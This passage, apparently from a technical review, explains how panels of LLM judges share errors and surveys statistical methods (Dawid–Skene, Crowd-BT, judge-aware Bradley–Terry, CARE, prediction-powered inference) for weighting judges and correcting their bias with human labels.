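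Models from the same company matched more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face after allowing for other characteristics. A shared base architecture, which was known only for the Hugging Face models, added another 8 points. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when their companies and architectures differed. Replacing every member of a panel with a better model may therefore make the panel more accurate but its members' remaining errors more alike.

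Kim and colleagues measured these patterns but didn't establish what causes them. The models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training text. The questions may also contribute, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and even unrelated test takers would then make the same mistake. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, especially among accurate models, which would give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong.

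The shared errors distorted evaluations when Kim and colleagues had the most accurate model from each company mark other models' answers against its own. For the reasons Dorner and colleagues gave, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. A second judge with the same wrong answers would repeat both distortions.

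Choosing judges from different companies helps only a little. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family correlated only 0.047 more on average than pairs from different families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93, perhaps because the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items.

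Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may bring little benefit. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, they both accept 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8%, of false claims. Replacing one judge with an equally accurate one from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the shared errors to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, the shared errors only fall to 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit.

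The researchers measured a drop of that size among 15 open-weight models, from an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family to 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These figures come from classifiers that read the models' internal activity, not from their written verdicts, so the exact values may not apply to an ordinary panel of judges.

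### What a unanimous verdict shows

When every judge agrees, the verdict is more likely to be right. Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9% of the 319 MNLI items on which they were unanimous, compared with 63.1% of the items on which at least one judge disagreed. An evaluator with time to check only some verdicts should usually start with the contested ones. But the panel was still wrong on 9.1% of the unanimous items, while judges whose errors were independent would have been wrong on only about 0.02%.

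Dietrich and List's model shows why agreement among judges who share the same evidence supports a verdict less than agreement among independent judges. Suppose two verdicts start out equally likely, the evidence points the right way 90% of the time, and each judge reads it correctly 80% of the time. A single judge is then right 74% of the time. If nine independent judges with that accuracy all agreed, the odds in favor of their verdict would be about 12,000 to 1. If the nine share the same evidence, the odds are only 9 to 1, because their agreement leaves almost no doubt about which verdict the evidence favors but doesn't reduce the 10% chance that the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and List therefore conclude that even a unanimous jury, however large, may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

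In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, as many as 37% of the claims that two language models both accepted were false. Agreement among repeated answers from one model can be even weaker evidence of correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. Across the models and tests in the study, agreement correlated positively but weakly with correctness, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59. Some Claude models also gave the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than expected by chance.

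An error that all judges share can't be detected from their scores alone. If three judges each give system C 6.5 points, C may deserve 6.5, or it may deserve 5 and all three may overrate it by 1.5. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores can distinguish these cases without further assumptions or an outside measure of quality. Averaging reduces the errors that make judges disagree, so low disagreement means only that few errors of that kind remain.

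The same applies to a whole ranking. If every judge places A above B, that rules out one judge's private preference as the reason, but not a preference they all share. Most of the judges that Gera and colleagues tested overrated Athene-70B compared with human voters, so a panel of them would probably have ranked it too high.

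## Estimating judge reliability without human labels

The judges in a panel are rarely equally good, and an evaluator who knew which were better could give them more weight. Without trusted labels, the evaluator has only the judges' verdicts. Judges that respond to quality should tend to agree with one another, while a judge that guesses agrees with the others only by chance. Several methods use this pattern to estimate each judge's reliability. They work only if the judges agree because they respond to quality, not because they make the same mistakes.

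### What agreement reveals

Suppose three judges decide whether answers are correct. Each judge has the same chance of being right on every answer, and their errors are independent. Two judges with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives a more convenient form:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

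Three judges form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. If Judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, Judges 1 and 3 on 58%, and Judges 2 and 3 on 56%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so Judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Judge 2 and 60% for Judge 3.

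But 0.64 also has a negative square root, −0.8, which would make Judge 1 right only 10% of the time. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 60%, so the evaluator has to assume that the judges are right more often than wrong.

Once the accuracies are known, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)), if errors are independent and correct and incorrect answers are equally common. The weights here are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41, so Judge 1 outvotes the other two combined.

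### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

The standard method for this problem comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were concerned with patient records, in which different observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the judges' error rates:

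1. Guess the true label of every response, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and calculate each judge's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each label is for each response.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

EM stands for expectation–maximization. In the software documentation of Toloka, a data-labeling company, step 3 is the E-step and step 2 the M-step.

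Suppose three judges mark 100 answers as correct or incorrect. All three agree on 45 answers. Judge 1 disagrees with the other two on 13, and Judges 2 and 3 each do so on 21. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that each judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, and that both kinds of answer are equally common.

Majority vote supplies the initial labels. Judge 1 contradicts them 13 times, so its estimated accuracy is 87%, while Judges 2 and 3 each get 79%. On the 13 answers where Judge 1 disagrees with both other judges, the odds that it is right are 87 to 13, or 6.7. The odds for each of the others are 79 to 21, or 3.8, and multiplying them gives about 14.2. The chance that Judge 1 is right on one of these answers is therefore 6.7 / (6.7 + 14.2), or 32%.

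In the next round, each of these 13 answers counts as 32% of a success for Judge 1 and 68% of a success for each of the others. The algorithm treats the other 87 answers the same way and calculates new accuracies.

| Round | Judge 1's accuracy | Accuracy of Judges 2 and 3 | Chance that Judge 1 is right when it stands alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (majority vote) | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| 2 | 85% | 74% | 41% |
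| 3 | 85% | 73% | 45% |
| 7 | 87% | 71% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 70% | 62% |

By round 7, Judge 1 is more likely than not to be right when it disagrees with both other judges. Dawid and Skene's abstract describes the procedure as slow but sure. The final accuracy estimates are correct, because independent judges with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70% would produce these counts on average. Siding with Judge 1 on the 13 answers where it disagrees with both others raises the expected number of correct labels from about 87 to 90.

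The full algorithm also estimates how common each label is, and replaces each judge's single accuracy with a table showing how often the judge gives each label when a particular label is true. This table can represent a judge like Zhu's Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted many missing facts but rejected almost none of those present. According to the manual for Stan, a statistics program, the model is fairly easy to extend to cases where not every judge labels every item.

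### The cost of estimating error rates

On a scale with K grades, each judge's table contains K(K − 1) independent numbers, which is two for a pass-or-fail verdict and 20 for a five-point scale. With a few hundred responses, some of those 20 numbers depend on only a handful of cases.

To test whether estimating error rates is worth it, Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, drew 100 panels of five judges from ten language models and compared the panels' combined scores with human ratings of news summaries (SummEval), chat responses (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22). The table shows the Spearman correlations.

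| Method | SummEval, 50 items | SummEval, all | Topical-Chat, 50 items | Topical-Chat, all | WMT22, 50 items | WMT22, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| Mean without the least-agreeing judge | 0.538 | 0.562 | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

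Dawid–Skene did worse than a simple mean on all three datasets when given 50 items, but better when given all the items, which ranged from 360 chat responses to 19,725 translations.

AGORA, Ahn's own method, needs fewer parameters because it treats the grades as ordered. On a five-point scale, each judge has five parameters, one for discrimination and four for the thresholds between grades. AGORA also uses scores on one criterion to improve the estimates for related criteria.

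Much of the benefit of weighting may come from ignoring one bad judge. Leaving out the judge that agreed least with the others gave about three-quarters of AGORA's gain on SummEval and a smaller share on Topical-Chat. On 50 translations, leaving out that judge did slightly better than AGORA.

Ahn proves that the possible gain from weighting judges by reliability, compared with taking the mean, grows as the judges differ more in reliability. If they are equally reliable, weighting cannot help, and errors in the estimated weights can only make the result worse. The proof assumes that judges' errors are independent given the true quality. Strong correlations between errors can distort the estimates, as on Kohli's MNLI items, where Dawid–Skene was right 70.7% of the time and a majority vote was right 72.0% of the time.

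### Judges that flip verdicts and judges that blur differences

Researchers have also added judge reliability to the Bradley–Terry model for pairwise verdicts. In the basic model, system i beats system j with probability a / (a + b), where a and b are their strengths. If s is the logarithm of a system's strength, the same probability is σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any difference into a probability.

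Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT for workers hired online. Each judge has a number η, the probability that it reports the true preference and not the reverse:

P(judge picks i over j) = ησ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − η)σ(s_j − s_i)

A perfect judge has an η of 1. A spammer who answers at random has an η of 0.5, so the model ignores their verdicts. A judge with an η of 0 is always wrong, perhaps because it misread the instructions, so the model uses the reverse of its verdicts.

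*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that LLM judges rarely behave like malicious workers. They differ more in how well they can tell similar responses apart. Its model therefore multiplies the gap between two systems by the judge's discrimination, γ:

P(judge picks i over j) = σ(γ(s_i − s_j))

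A judge with a γ near 0 chooses almost at random, while a large γ makes the verdict almost certain even when the gap is small. The table compares a Crowd-BT judge (η = 0.8) with a judge-aware one (γ = 0.5).

| Gap between the systems, s_i − s_j | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | Judge-aware, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 56% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 80% | 98% |

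The two judges behave almost identically when the systems are fairly close. At the widest gap, the Crowd-BT judge still picks the weaker system one time in five, while the judge-aware one almost never does.

Both models have a mirror-image solution, as the agreement rates did. In Crowd-BT, reversing the ranking and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and colleagues recommend starting the calculation with every η at 1, which is reasonable if the workers are better than random on average. The judge-aware model requires every γ to be positive, so it can't represent a judge that consistently reverses the true order.

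The judge-aware model also assumes that at least two systems differ in strength, because otherwise every judge would appear to be guessing. It assumes that a given judge's γ is the same for every kind of question, and that the judges' errors are independent after accounting for the systems' strengths. As the paper points out, γ measures how sharply a judge follows the model's learned ranking, not how often the judge is objectively correct.

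### How much the weights help

In a test, the judge-aware model was fitted to verdicts from two judges the researchers considered good and six they considered weaker. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with a reference ranking, compared with 0.83 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that weighted the judges equally.

However, the reference was the judge-aware model's own ranking from the complete data, and a weighted ranking from part of the data will naturally resemble one from all of it. The gain shows that the model can recover its full-data ranking from a mostly weak panel, but it doesn't show that this ranking is correct.

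The weights only partly matched the researchers' expectations. The two judges chosen as good had the highest values of γ, 3.51 and 2.91, and one of the weaker judges had a γ of only 0.05. But Qwen3-235B, also in the weaker group, had a γ of 2.84, almost as high as the second good judge. Both good judges were Moonshot AI models, so shared tendencies may account for some of their agreement.

The comparison with human votes is better evidence because the reference doesn't come from the model. Ten LLMs judged 20 early Chatbot Arena systems, and the judge-aware ranking correlated at 0.9955 with the human ranking, compared with 0.9699 when all judges were weighted equally. Three swaps between neighboring systems would lower a perfect correlation to 0.9955.

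Both values are high partly because the systems ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker models such as LLaMA-13B. The judge-aware model moved GPT-4 from third place to first, as the researchers expected. But the estimated strengths were 0.728 for GPT-4 and 0.725 for Claude-v1, with 95% intervals about 0.4 wide, so the data don't establish which of the two is stronger.

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar model called BT-σ. It divides the gap between two candidates by a number for each judge instead of multiplying it, so a small number means the judge distinguishes strongly between candidates. The main difference is that BT-σ uses the probability a judge assigns to each response, not just its choice, so a 51% verdict counts for less than a 95% one. Qian and colleagues calculated these probabilities from the judges' internal scores for possible next tokens, which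 limited them to open-weight models.

They tested eight small models on SummEval. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with human rankings of the summaries of each article.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average of all judges' probabilities | 0.452 |
| Bradley–Terry with choices only | 0.473 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.484 |
| Bradley–Terry with probabilities | 0.494 |
| BT-σ | 0.505 |
| Gemma-2-9B alone, Bradley–Terry with probabilities | 0.504 |

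BT-σ did better than the other ways of combining judges, but only about as well as the best single judge. That is still useful to an evaluator who doesn't know in advance which judge is best.

The learned weights correlated more strongly with how well the judges avoided cycles (0.90), such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, than with their accuracy (0.72). A judge can avoid cycles without being accurate. For example, a judge that always picks the longer response never produces a cycle, because responses can be ordered by length.

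### When most judges share a bias

Suppose four judges compare 100 pairs of responses. The longer response is better in 60 pairs and the shorter one in 40. Judges 1, 2 and 3 each pick the longer response 90% of the time, regardless of quality, and their exceptions are independent. Judge 4 picks the better response 90% of the time, regardless of length.

| | Picks the longer response | Picks the better response | Accuracy estimated without labels |
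|---|---|---|---|
| Judges 1, 2 and 3, each | 90% | 58% | 90% |
| Judge 4 | 58% | 90% | 58% |

With enough such pairs, the version of Dawid–Skene with one accuracy per judge gives the numbers in the last column. It correctly recovers a hidden property that three judges follow closely and one follows loosely, but that property is length. Each biased judge gets a weight of 2.20 and Judge 4, the accurate one, gets 0.32, so Judge 4 can never change the outcome.

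The weighted panel is right on about 59 pairs. With equal weights and ties decided at random, it would have been right on about 64, because Judge 4 could then force a tie when the other judges split. Judge 4 alone would have been right on 90.

A better algorithm could not solve this problem. Suppose instead that Judges 1, 2 and 3 pick the better response 90% of the time, and Judge 4 picks the longer one 90% of the time. Judge 4 then picks the better response in only 58% of pairs. Every combination of verdicts is exactly as common as before, although the accurate judges are now in the majority. Any method that uses only the verdicts must give the same reliability estimates for both panels, so it will be wrong about one of them.

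Qian and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the same example, a shared preference for long responses. BT-σ can favor a consistent minority over erratic judges, but it can't distinguish a correct minority from a consistently biased majority.

### Modeling the shared bias

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate quality from confounders, meaning other influences that several judges share. Dawid–Skene explains agreement between judges with a single hidden property, whereas CARE allows several, so one might represent quality and another length.

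The method attributes some of the relationships between the judges' scores to direct links between particular judges, such as two models from the same family, and the rest to a few hidden factors that affect many judges at once. One version, CARE-SVD, is for numerical scores. Another, CARE-Tensor, treats quality and the confounder as categories, such as good or bad for quality and long or short for the confounder.

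After CARE finds several factors, it must identify which one is quality. By default, it selects the factor that causes the strongest shared variation among the judges. In the example with four judges, that factor is length, so the default would be wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest two alternatives for such cases. One is to choose the factor that affects all judges most evenly, but that would also fail here, since length influences three judges and quality only one. The other is to check the factors against human ratings of a small set of responses, which could identify the right one.

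Separating the factors also requires assumptions. The theory behind CARE-SVD assumes that the hidden factors are unrelated and that the judges' sensitivities to one factor are unrelated overall to their sensitivities to another. But complete answers are often longer than incomplete ones, so length and quality may be hard to separate. CARE-Tensor needs three groups of judges whose errors are independent of one another once quality and the confounder are known.

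Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with panels of 11 to 20 small models. On six datasets with numerical ratings, CARE-SVD's error was on average 17% lower than that of a simple mean. The largest improvement they highlight, 26.8%, is over a majority vote on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot responses. The improvement over the mean there was only 9%. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions on six other datasets.

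| Dataset | Mean | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments | 69.0 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU-BETTER | 72.6 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU-SAFER | 71.7 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP | 63.4 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summarize | 68.3 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beat the mean on all six datasets, in one case by 13 percentage points. CARE-SVD did best on two datasets but did worse than the mean on three, perhaps because the strongest shared factor in those three was not quality. An evaluator without labels wouldn't know which version to trust.

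CARE also made scores harder to manipulate. Adding fake citations to responses changed the mean score by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale, but changed CARE-SVD's score by 0.23.

CARE did less well in Ahn's tests. With panels of five judges, it did no better than the mean on 50 items and only slightly better on the full datasets. Five judges may be too few to reveal several hidden factors.

### Why two score levels are easier than three

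An evaluator may be able to rank systems correctly without knowing how accurate the judge is. *LLMs Judging LLMs* proves that a single imperfect judge that only accepts or rejects each response is enough under two assumptions. The first, constancy, is that the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate whichever system wrote the response. The second is that it accepts good responses more often than bad ones.

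Let a be the share of good responses that the judge accepts, b the share of bad ones it accepts, and q the share of a system's responses that are good. The system's pass rate is then

pass rate = qa + (1 − q)b = b + q(a − b)

Because the judge accepts good responses at a higher rate (a) than bad ones (b), a system with a larger share of good responses always has a higher pass rate. If the judge accepts 70% of good responses and 40% of bad ones, a system with 50% good responses passes 55% of the time, and one with 60% passes 58% of the time. The evaluator can therefore rank the systems by pass rate without knowing either acceptance rate.

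The theorem also covers judges that treat their own responses differently, as long as there are at least two judges and four systems. Suppose systems A and B are also the judges. A's verdicts on B, C and D are usable, as are B's on A, C and D. Both judges' pass rates rise linearly with true quality, so C and D can serve as two fixed points for converting one judge's scale to the other's, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius and Fahrenheit. The evaluator can then compare A with B.

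Constancy is a demanding assumption. Qwen3-14B violated it on the solar cell questions, where it was especially lenient towards the worst system's wrong answers.

With three or more score levels, even perfect constancy may not be enough. Suppose a judge scores 100 responses from each of two systems on a scale from 1 to 3. The table shows two explanations for the same scores. Each cell gives the number of 1s, 2s and 3s, and the mean.

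| System | Judge's scores | True scores if the judge is flawless | True scores if the judge gives a 1 to a quarter of the responses that deserve a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 60, 20 (mean 2.00) | 20, 60, 20 (mean 2.00) | 0, 80, 20 (mean 2.20) |
| B | 40, 15, 45 (mean 2.05) | 40, 15, 45 (mean 2.05) | 35, 20, 45 (mean 2.10) |

B is better if the judge is flawless, but A is better if the judge is harsh on middling responses, because more of A's responses then deserve a 2. In both cases, the judge treats the systems alike and is less likely to give a 1 to a better response. Scoring more responses wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the expected share of each score is the same in both.

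*LLMs Judging LLMs* shows that this ambiguity can remain with any number of judges if the evaluator knows only how often each judge gives each score. Dawid–Skene also uses data on which judges agree on which responses, but using this data requires assuming that the judges' errors are independent.

Converting every score to pass or fail avoids the ambiguity, but it compares how many responses pass rather than their average quality. If only a 3 counts as a pass, B wins by 45 to 20 under both explanations, even if A's responses are better on average.

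The paper uses a Bayesian model that accounts for many possible sets of error rates instead of choosing one. It gives more weight to judges whose scores are usually close to the true ones. It also allows some violations of constancy. Each system gets a range of plausible ranks, which is wide when different assumptions about the judges lead to different rankings.

The researchers compared these ranges with those from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the questions and so captures only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The middle columns show how often a system's reference rank fell within its 95% range. The last two show rank correlations with the reference ranking.

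| Benchmark | In range, bootstrap | In range, Bayesian | Correlation, simple average | Correlation, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56% | 89% | 0.922 | 0.916 |
| MMLU Pro | 47% | 100% | 0.884 | 0.940 |
| Omni-MATH | 37% | 74% | 0.767 | 0.791 |
| SummEval | 73% | 92% | 0.885 | 0.888 |
| MT-Bench | 100% | 100% | 0.943 | 1.000 |

The Bayesian method mainly helps by estimating uncertainty more realistically. Its rankings were often only slightly better than those from a simple average, and on GPQA they were slightly worse. Its wider uncertainty ranges leave more systems tied. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, the ranges were still too narrow, because they contained 74% of ranks when they should have contained 95%.

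An evaluator can also use the model to test how much a ranking depends on each assumption. Changing the assumed ability of the judges to tell scores apart hardly affected any of the five rankings, although three of the benchmarks had more than two score levels. Allowing large violations of constancy had more effect. The new rankings for GPQA, SummEval and MT-Bench still correlated above 0.95 with the originals, but the correlation fell to 0.86 for Omni-MATH and 0.77 for MMLU Pro. For rankings that change this much, the researchers recommend adding firmer knowledge about the judges or collecting trusted labels.

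## What human labels can correct

A modest number of trusted labels can reveal a bias that most judges on a panel share, which the panel's verdicts alone can't. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that using only a small labeled set gives an imprecise estimate of a system's quality, while using only a judge's scores gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023, combines the labels with the scores.

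### Subtracting the judge's bias

The judge scores a large number of a system's responses, and people label a small random sample that the judge also scores. The average difference between the labels and the judge's scores on that sample is an estimate of the judge's bias, which the evaluator then removes:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + (human average − judge's average) on the labeled sample

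In this invented example, the judge passes or fails 1,000 unlabeled and 100 labeled responses from each of two systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, unlabeled responses | 70% | 76% |
| Judge's pass rate, labeled responses | 71% | 75% |
| Human pass rate, labeled responses | 80% | 66% |
| Correction | +9 points | −9 points |
| Corrected pass rate | 79% | 67% |

The judge alone puts B ahead by 6 points. After the correction, A leads by 12.

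With N unlabeled and n labeled responses, the corrected estimate has

variance = variance of judge's scores / N + variance of (human label − judge's score) / n

More judge scores shrink only the first term. The second depends on the number of human labels and how closely the judge's scores match them. Suppose that, among A's 100 labeled responses, the judge rejected 12 that people accepted and accepted 3 that people rejected. The standard error of A's corrected pass rate is then 4.0 percentage points, the same as the human labels alone would give, so the judge's scores add no precision.

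A refinement called PPI++ solves this by mixing the two estimates:

tuned estimate = λ × PPI estimate + (1 − λ) × human average

The best λ for A is about 0.49, which gives a pass rate of 79.5% and lowers the standard error to 3.2 points. Human labels alone would need about 153 responses for the same precision. With the best λ, the result is never less precise than the human average, but the evaluator has to estimate λ from the labels, and the estimate is unreliable when there are very few. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents software that does not report a correction from fewer than 15 labels.

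Researchers often skip the correction because their judge agrees well with people. In Arawjo's simulations, significance tests on raw judge scores produced too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, this risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because such a judge has little noise, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

### One correction per system

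A bias that is equal for all systems doesn't change their ranking, and neither does subtracting it. The correction can fix a ranking only if the evaluator estimates the bias separately for each system. With 100 labels per system, a leaderboard of ten systems needs 1,000 labels, and each new system needs 100 more.

Evaluators can try to save labels by measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them. If the judge accepts a share a of good responses and a share b of bad ones, a system's true share of good responses is

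true share = (pass rate − b) / (a − b)

Applying this formula to two systems divides the gap between their pass rates by a − b. The gap gets wider, but its direction stays the same as long as the judge accepts good responses more often than bad ones. Using the same correction for both systems therefore can't fix a wrong ranking. *LLMs Judging LLMs* proved that the raw pass rates already give the correct order if the error rates are the same for both systems. If the error rates differ, the correction can widen a gap that favors the wrong system.

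*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a case. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Subject | True lead | Raw judge scores | Shared correction | PPI++ for each system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
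| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

In biology, a − b was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 points by 0.38 gives about −33 points. The 95% interval for the shared correction ran from −49 to −19 points, so an evaluator would have been confident that Qwen was better.

Separate corrections restored the right direction but exaggerated Gemma's lead, and their interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points also excluded the true value. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave much the same pattern. Fiedler recommends measuring a − b for each system before trusting any corrected comparison. If a − b is low, the claim should be weaker, even if one of the estimators gives a plausible result.

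The same idea works for pairwise votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines human votes with a judge's predictions in a Bradley–Terry model. Its method, PP-Rank, gives the judge a separate weight for each pair of systems, so the judge counts for little on pairs where it predicts the votes badly. Because platforms show some pairs more often than others, PP-Rank also gives more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs.

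Human votes alone can leave a ranking very uncertain. On Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the top model's plausible ranks ranged from 1 to 29. In experiments that used real responses and judge scores, PP-Rank gave narrower ranges than human votes alone.

But a judge can't replace the voters entirely. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a platform gradually stops asking people about a pair whose votes are split, its estimate of that pair's win rate can't keep improving at the usual rate. The voters would be unnecessary only if the judge predicted every vote, and people disagree too much for that.

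### Why the saving is at most half

How many labels a judge can save depends on the correlation r between its verdicts and the labels. Even with unlimited judge scores, PPI++ multiplies the effective number of labels by no more than

1 / (1 − r²)

A set of 100 labels is worth at most 125 labels when r² is 0.2, 167 when it is 0.4, 200 when it is 0.5, and 1,000 when it is 0.9. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if r² is about 0.4 or higher and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

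Dorner and colleagues prove that when both labels and verdicts are pass or fail, no other unbiased method does better with the same random sample. Their main theorem concerns judges that are no better than the system they evaluate. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the system's responses are good, r² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

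To see where the limit comes from, suppose a system answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the judge's verdict is right on 95 of the 100 answers. In the best case for the evaluator, the judge catches all five wrong answers, and its five mistakes are all rejections of correct ones. It then rejects ten answers, only five of which are wrong. Here r² is 0.47, so 100 human labels used with the judge are as informative as 190 without it. If the judge makes more mistakes than the system, most of its rejections are of correct answers even in the best case.

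A judge could reach 95% agreement by accepting every answer if 95% of the answers are correct. Its verdicts would give no information about which answers are wrong, so the evaluator would need as many human labels as without the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%, there are cases in which the judge saves no labels, even if its average score is exactly right.

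The limit is much lower for yes-or-no questions when the systems are right wherever the judge is right. In this situation, a judge has been shown to reverse the true ranking, and 100 human labels are worth at most about 112.

Dorner and colleagues calculated r² from existing results to see how much real judges could save. On MMLU, leading models of 2024 marked other models' answers by comparing them with their own. The best possible multiplier was below two, often far below, except when these models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, the researchers compared GPT-4's verdicts with the expert majority, excluding ties. The multiplier came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it. These are upper limits that assume unlimited judge scores, so the savings in practice would be smaller.

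More informative verdicts helped a little. When Llama 3.1 405B assigned each answer a probability instead of only accepting or rejecting it, the multiplier rose for every system. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5. Treating each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately also made little difference. With Claude judging the weaker GPT-4, the multiplier exceeded two in only six subjects.

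A judge that is clearly better than the system can save more. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, where ε is at most 1, the multiplier can't exceed

2 / ε

A judge with half as many mistakes could therefore make each label worth up to four, and one with a tenth as many could make it worth up to 20. Evaluators can expect such savings when a leading model judges a small, cheap one, or when checking a response is much easier than producing it. Reliable labels are hardest to get when a new system is as good as the best available judge, and evaluators can't expect these savings in that case.

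### Limiting the judge's error rates

PPI assumes nothing about how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to get more from the same labels by limiting the judge's possible error rates. Their method estimates three numbers together: the system's failure rate, the share of failures that the judge detects, and the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. It uses constrained maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make all the human and judge labels most probable while keeping the judge's two rates within given bounds.

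The bounds can come from outside knowledge, but Shen and colleagues calculate them from the human labels. If people find 20 failures and the judge detected 16 of them, the bounds on the judge's detection rate are roughly 67% and 87%. If the judge detected 160 of 200 failures, the bounds narrow to about 76% and 83%.

Knowing the judge's error rates would be very valuable. Suppose r² is 0.4 and the evaluator has ten judge labels for every human one. If the evaluator knew both error rates exactly, each human label would be as informative as five used without the judge, according to the paper's formulas. If the evaluator has to estimate the error rates without any bounds on them, each human label is equivalent to only about 1.6. Dorner and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to the first case because it assumes the evaluator knows nothing about the judge beyond the data.

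Wrong bounds produce a wrong estimate. Suppose a system fails 10% of the time, and the judge detects 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable responses. It then flags 17% of all responses. An evaluator who assumes that it wrongly flags only 5% would conclude from the judge's labels that the failure rate is

(17 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 16%

A mistake of the same size in the detection rate, 85% instead of 80%, would give 9.3%, which is much closer to the truth. When failures are rare, the false alarm rate is therefore more important to get right.

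Human labels correct part of the bias in the estimate, but Shen and colleagues show that the remaining bias doesn't shrink if both sets of labels grow in the same proportion. With few labels, the constrained estimate can still be better, because it reduces noise by more than it adds bias. Beyond a certain number of labels, the unconstrained estimate is better. Halving the error in the assumed rates roughly quadruples that number.

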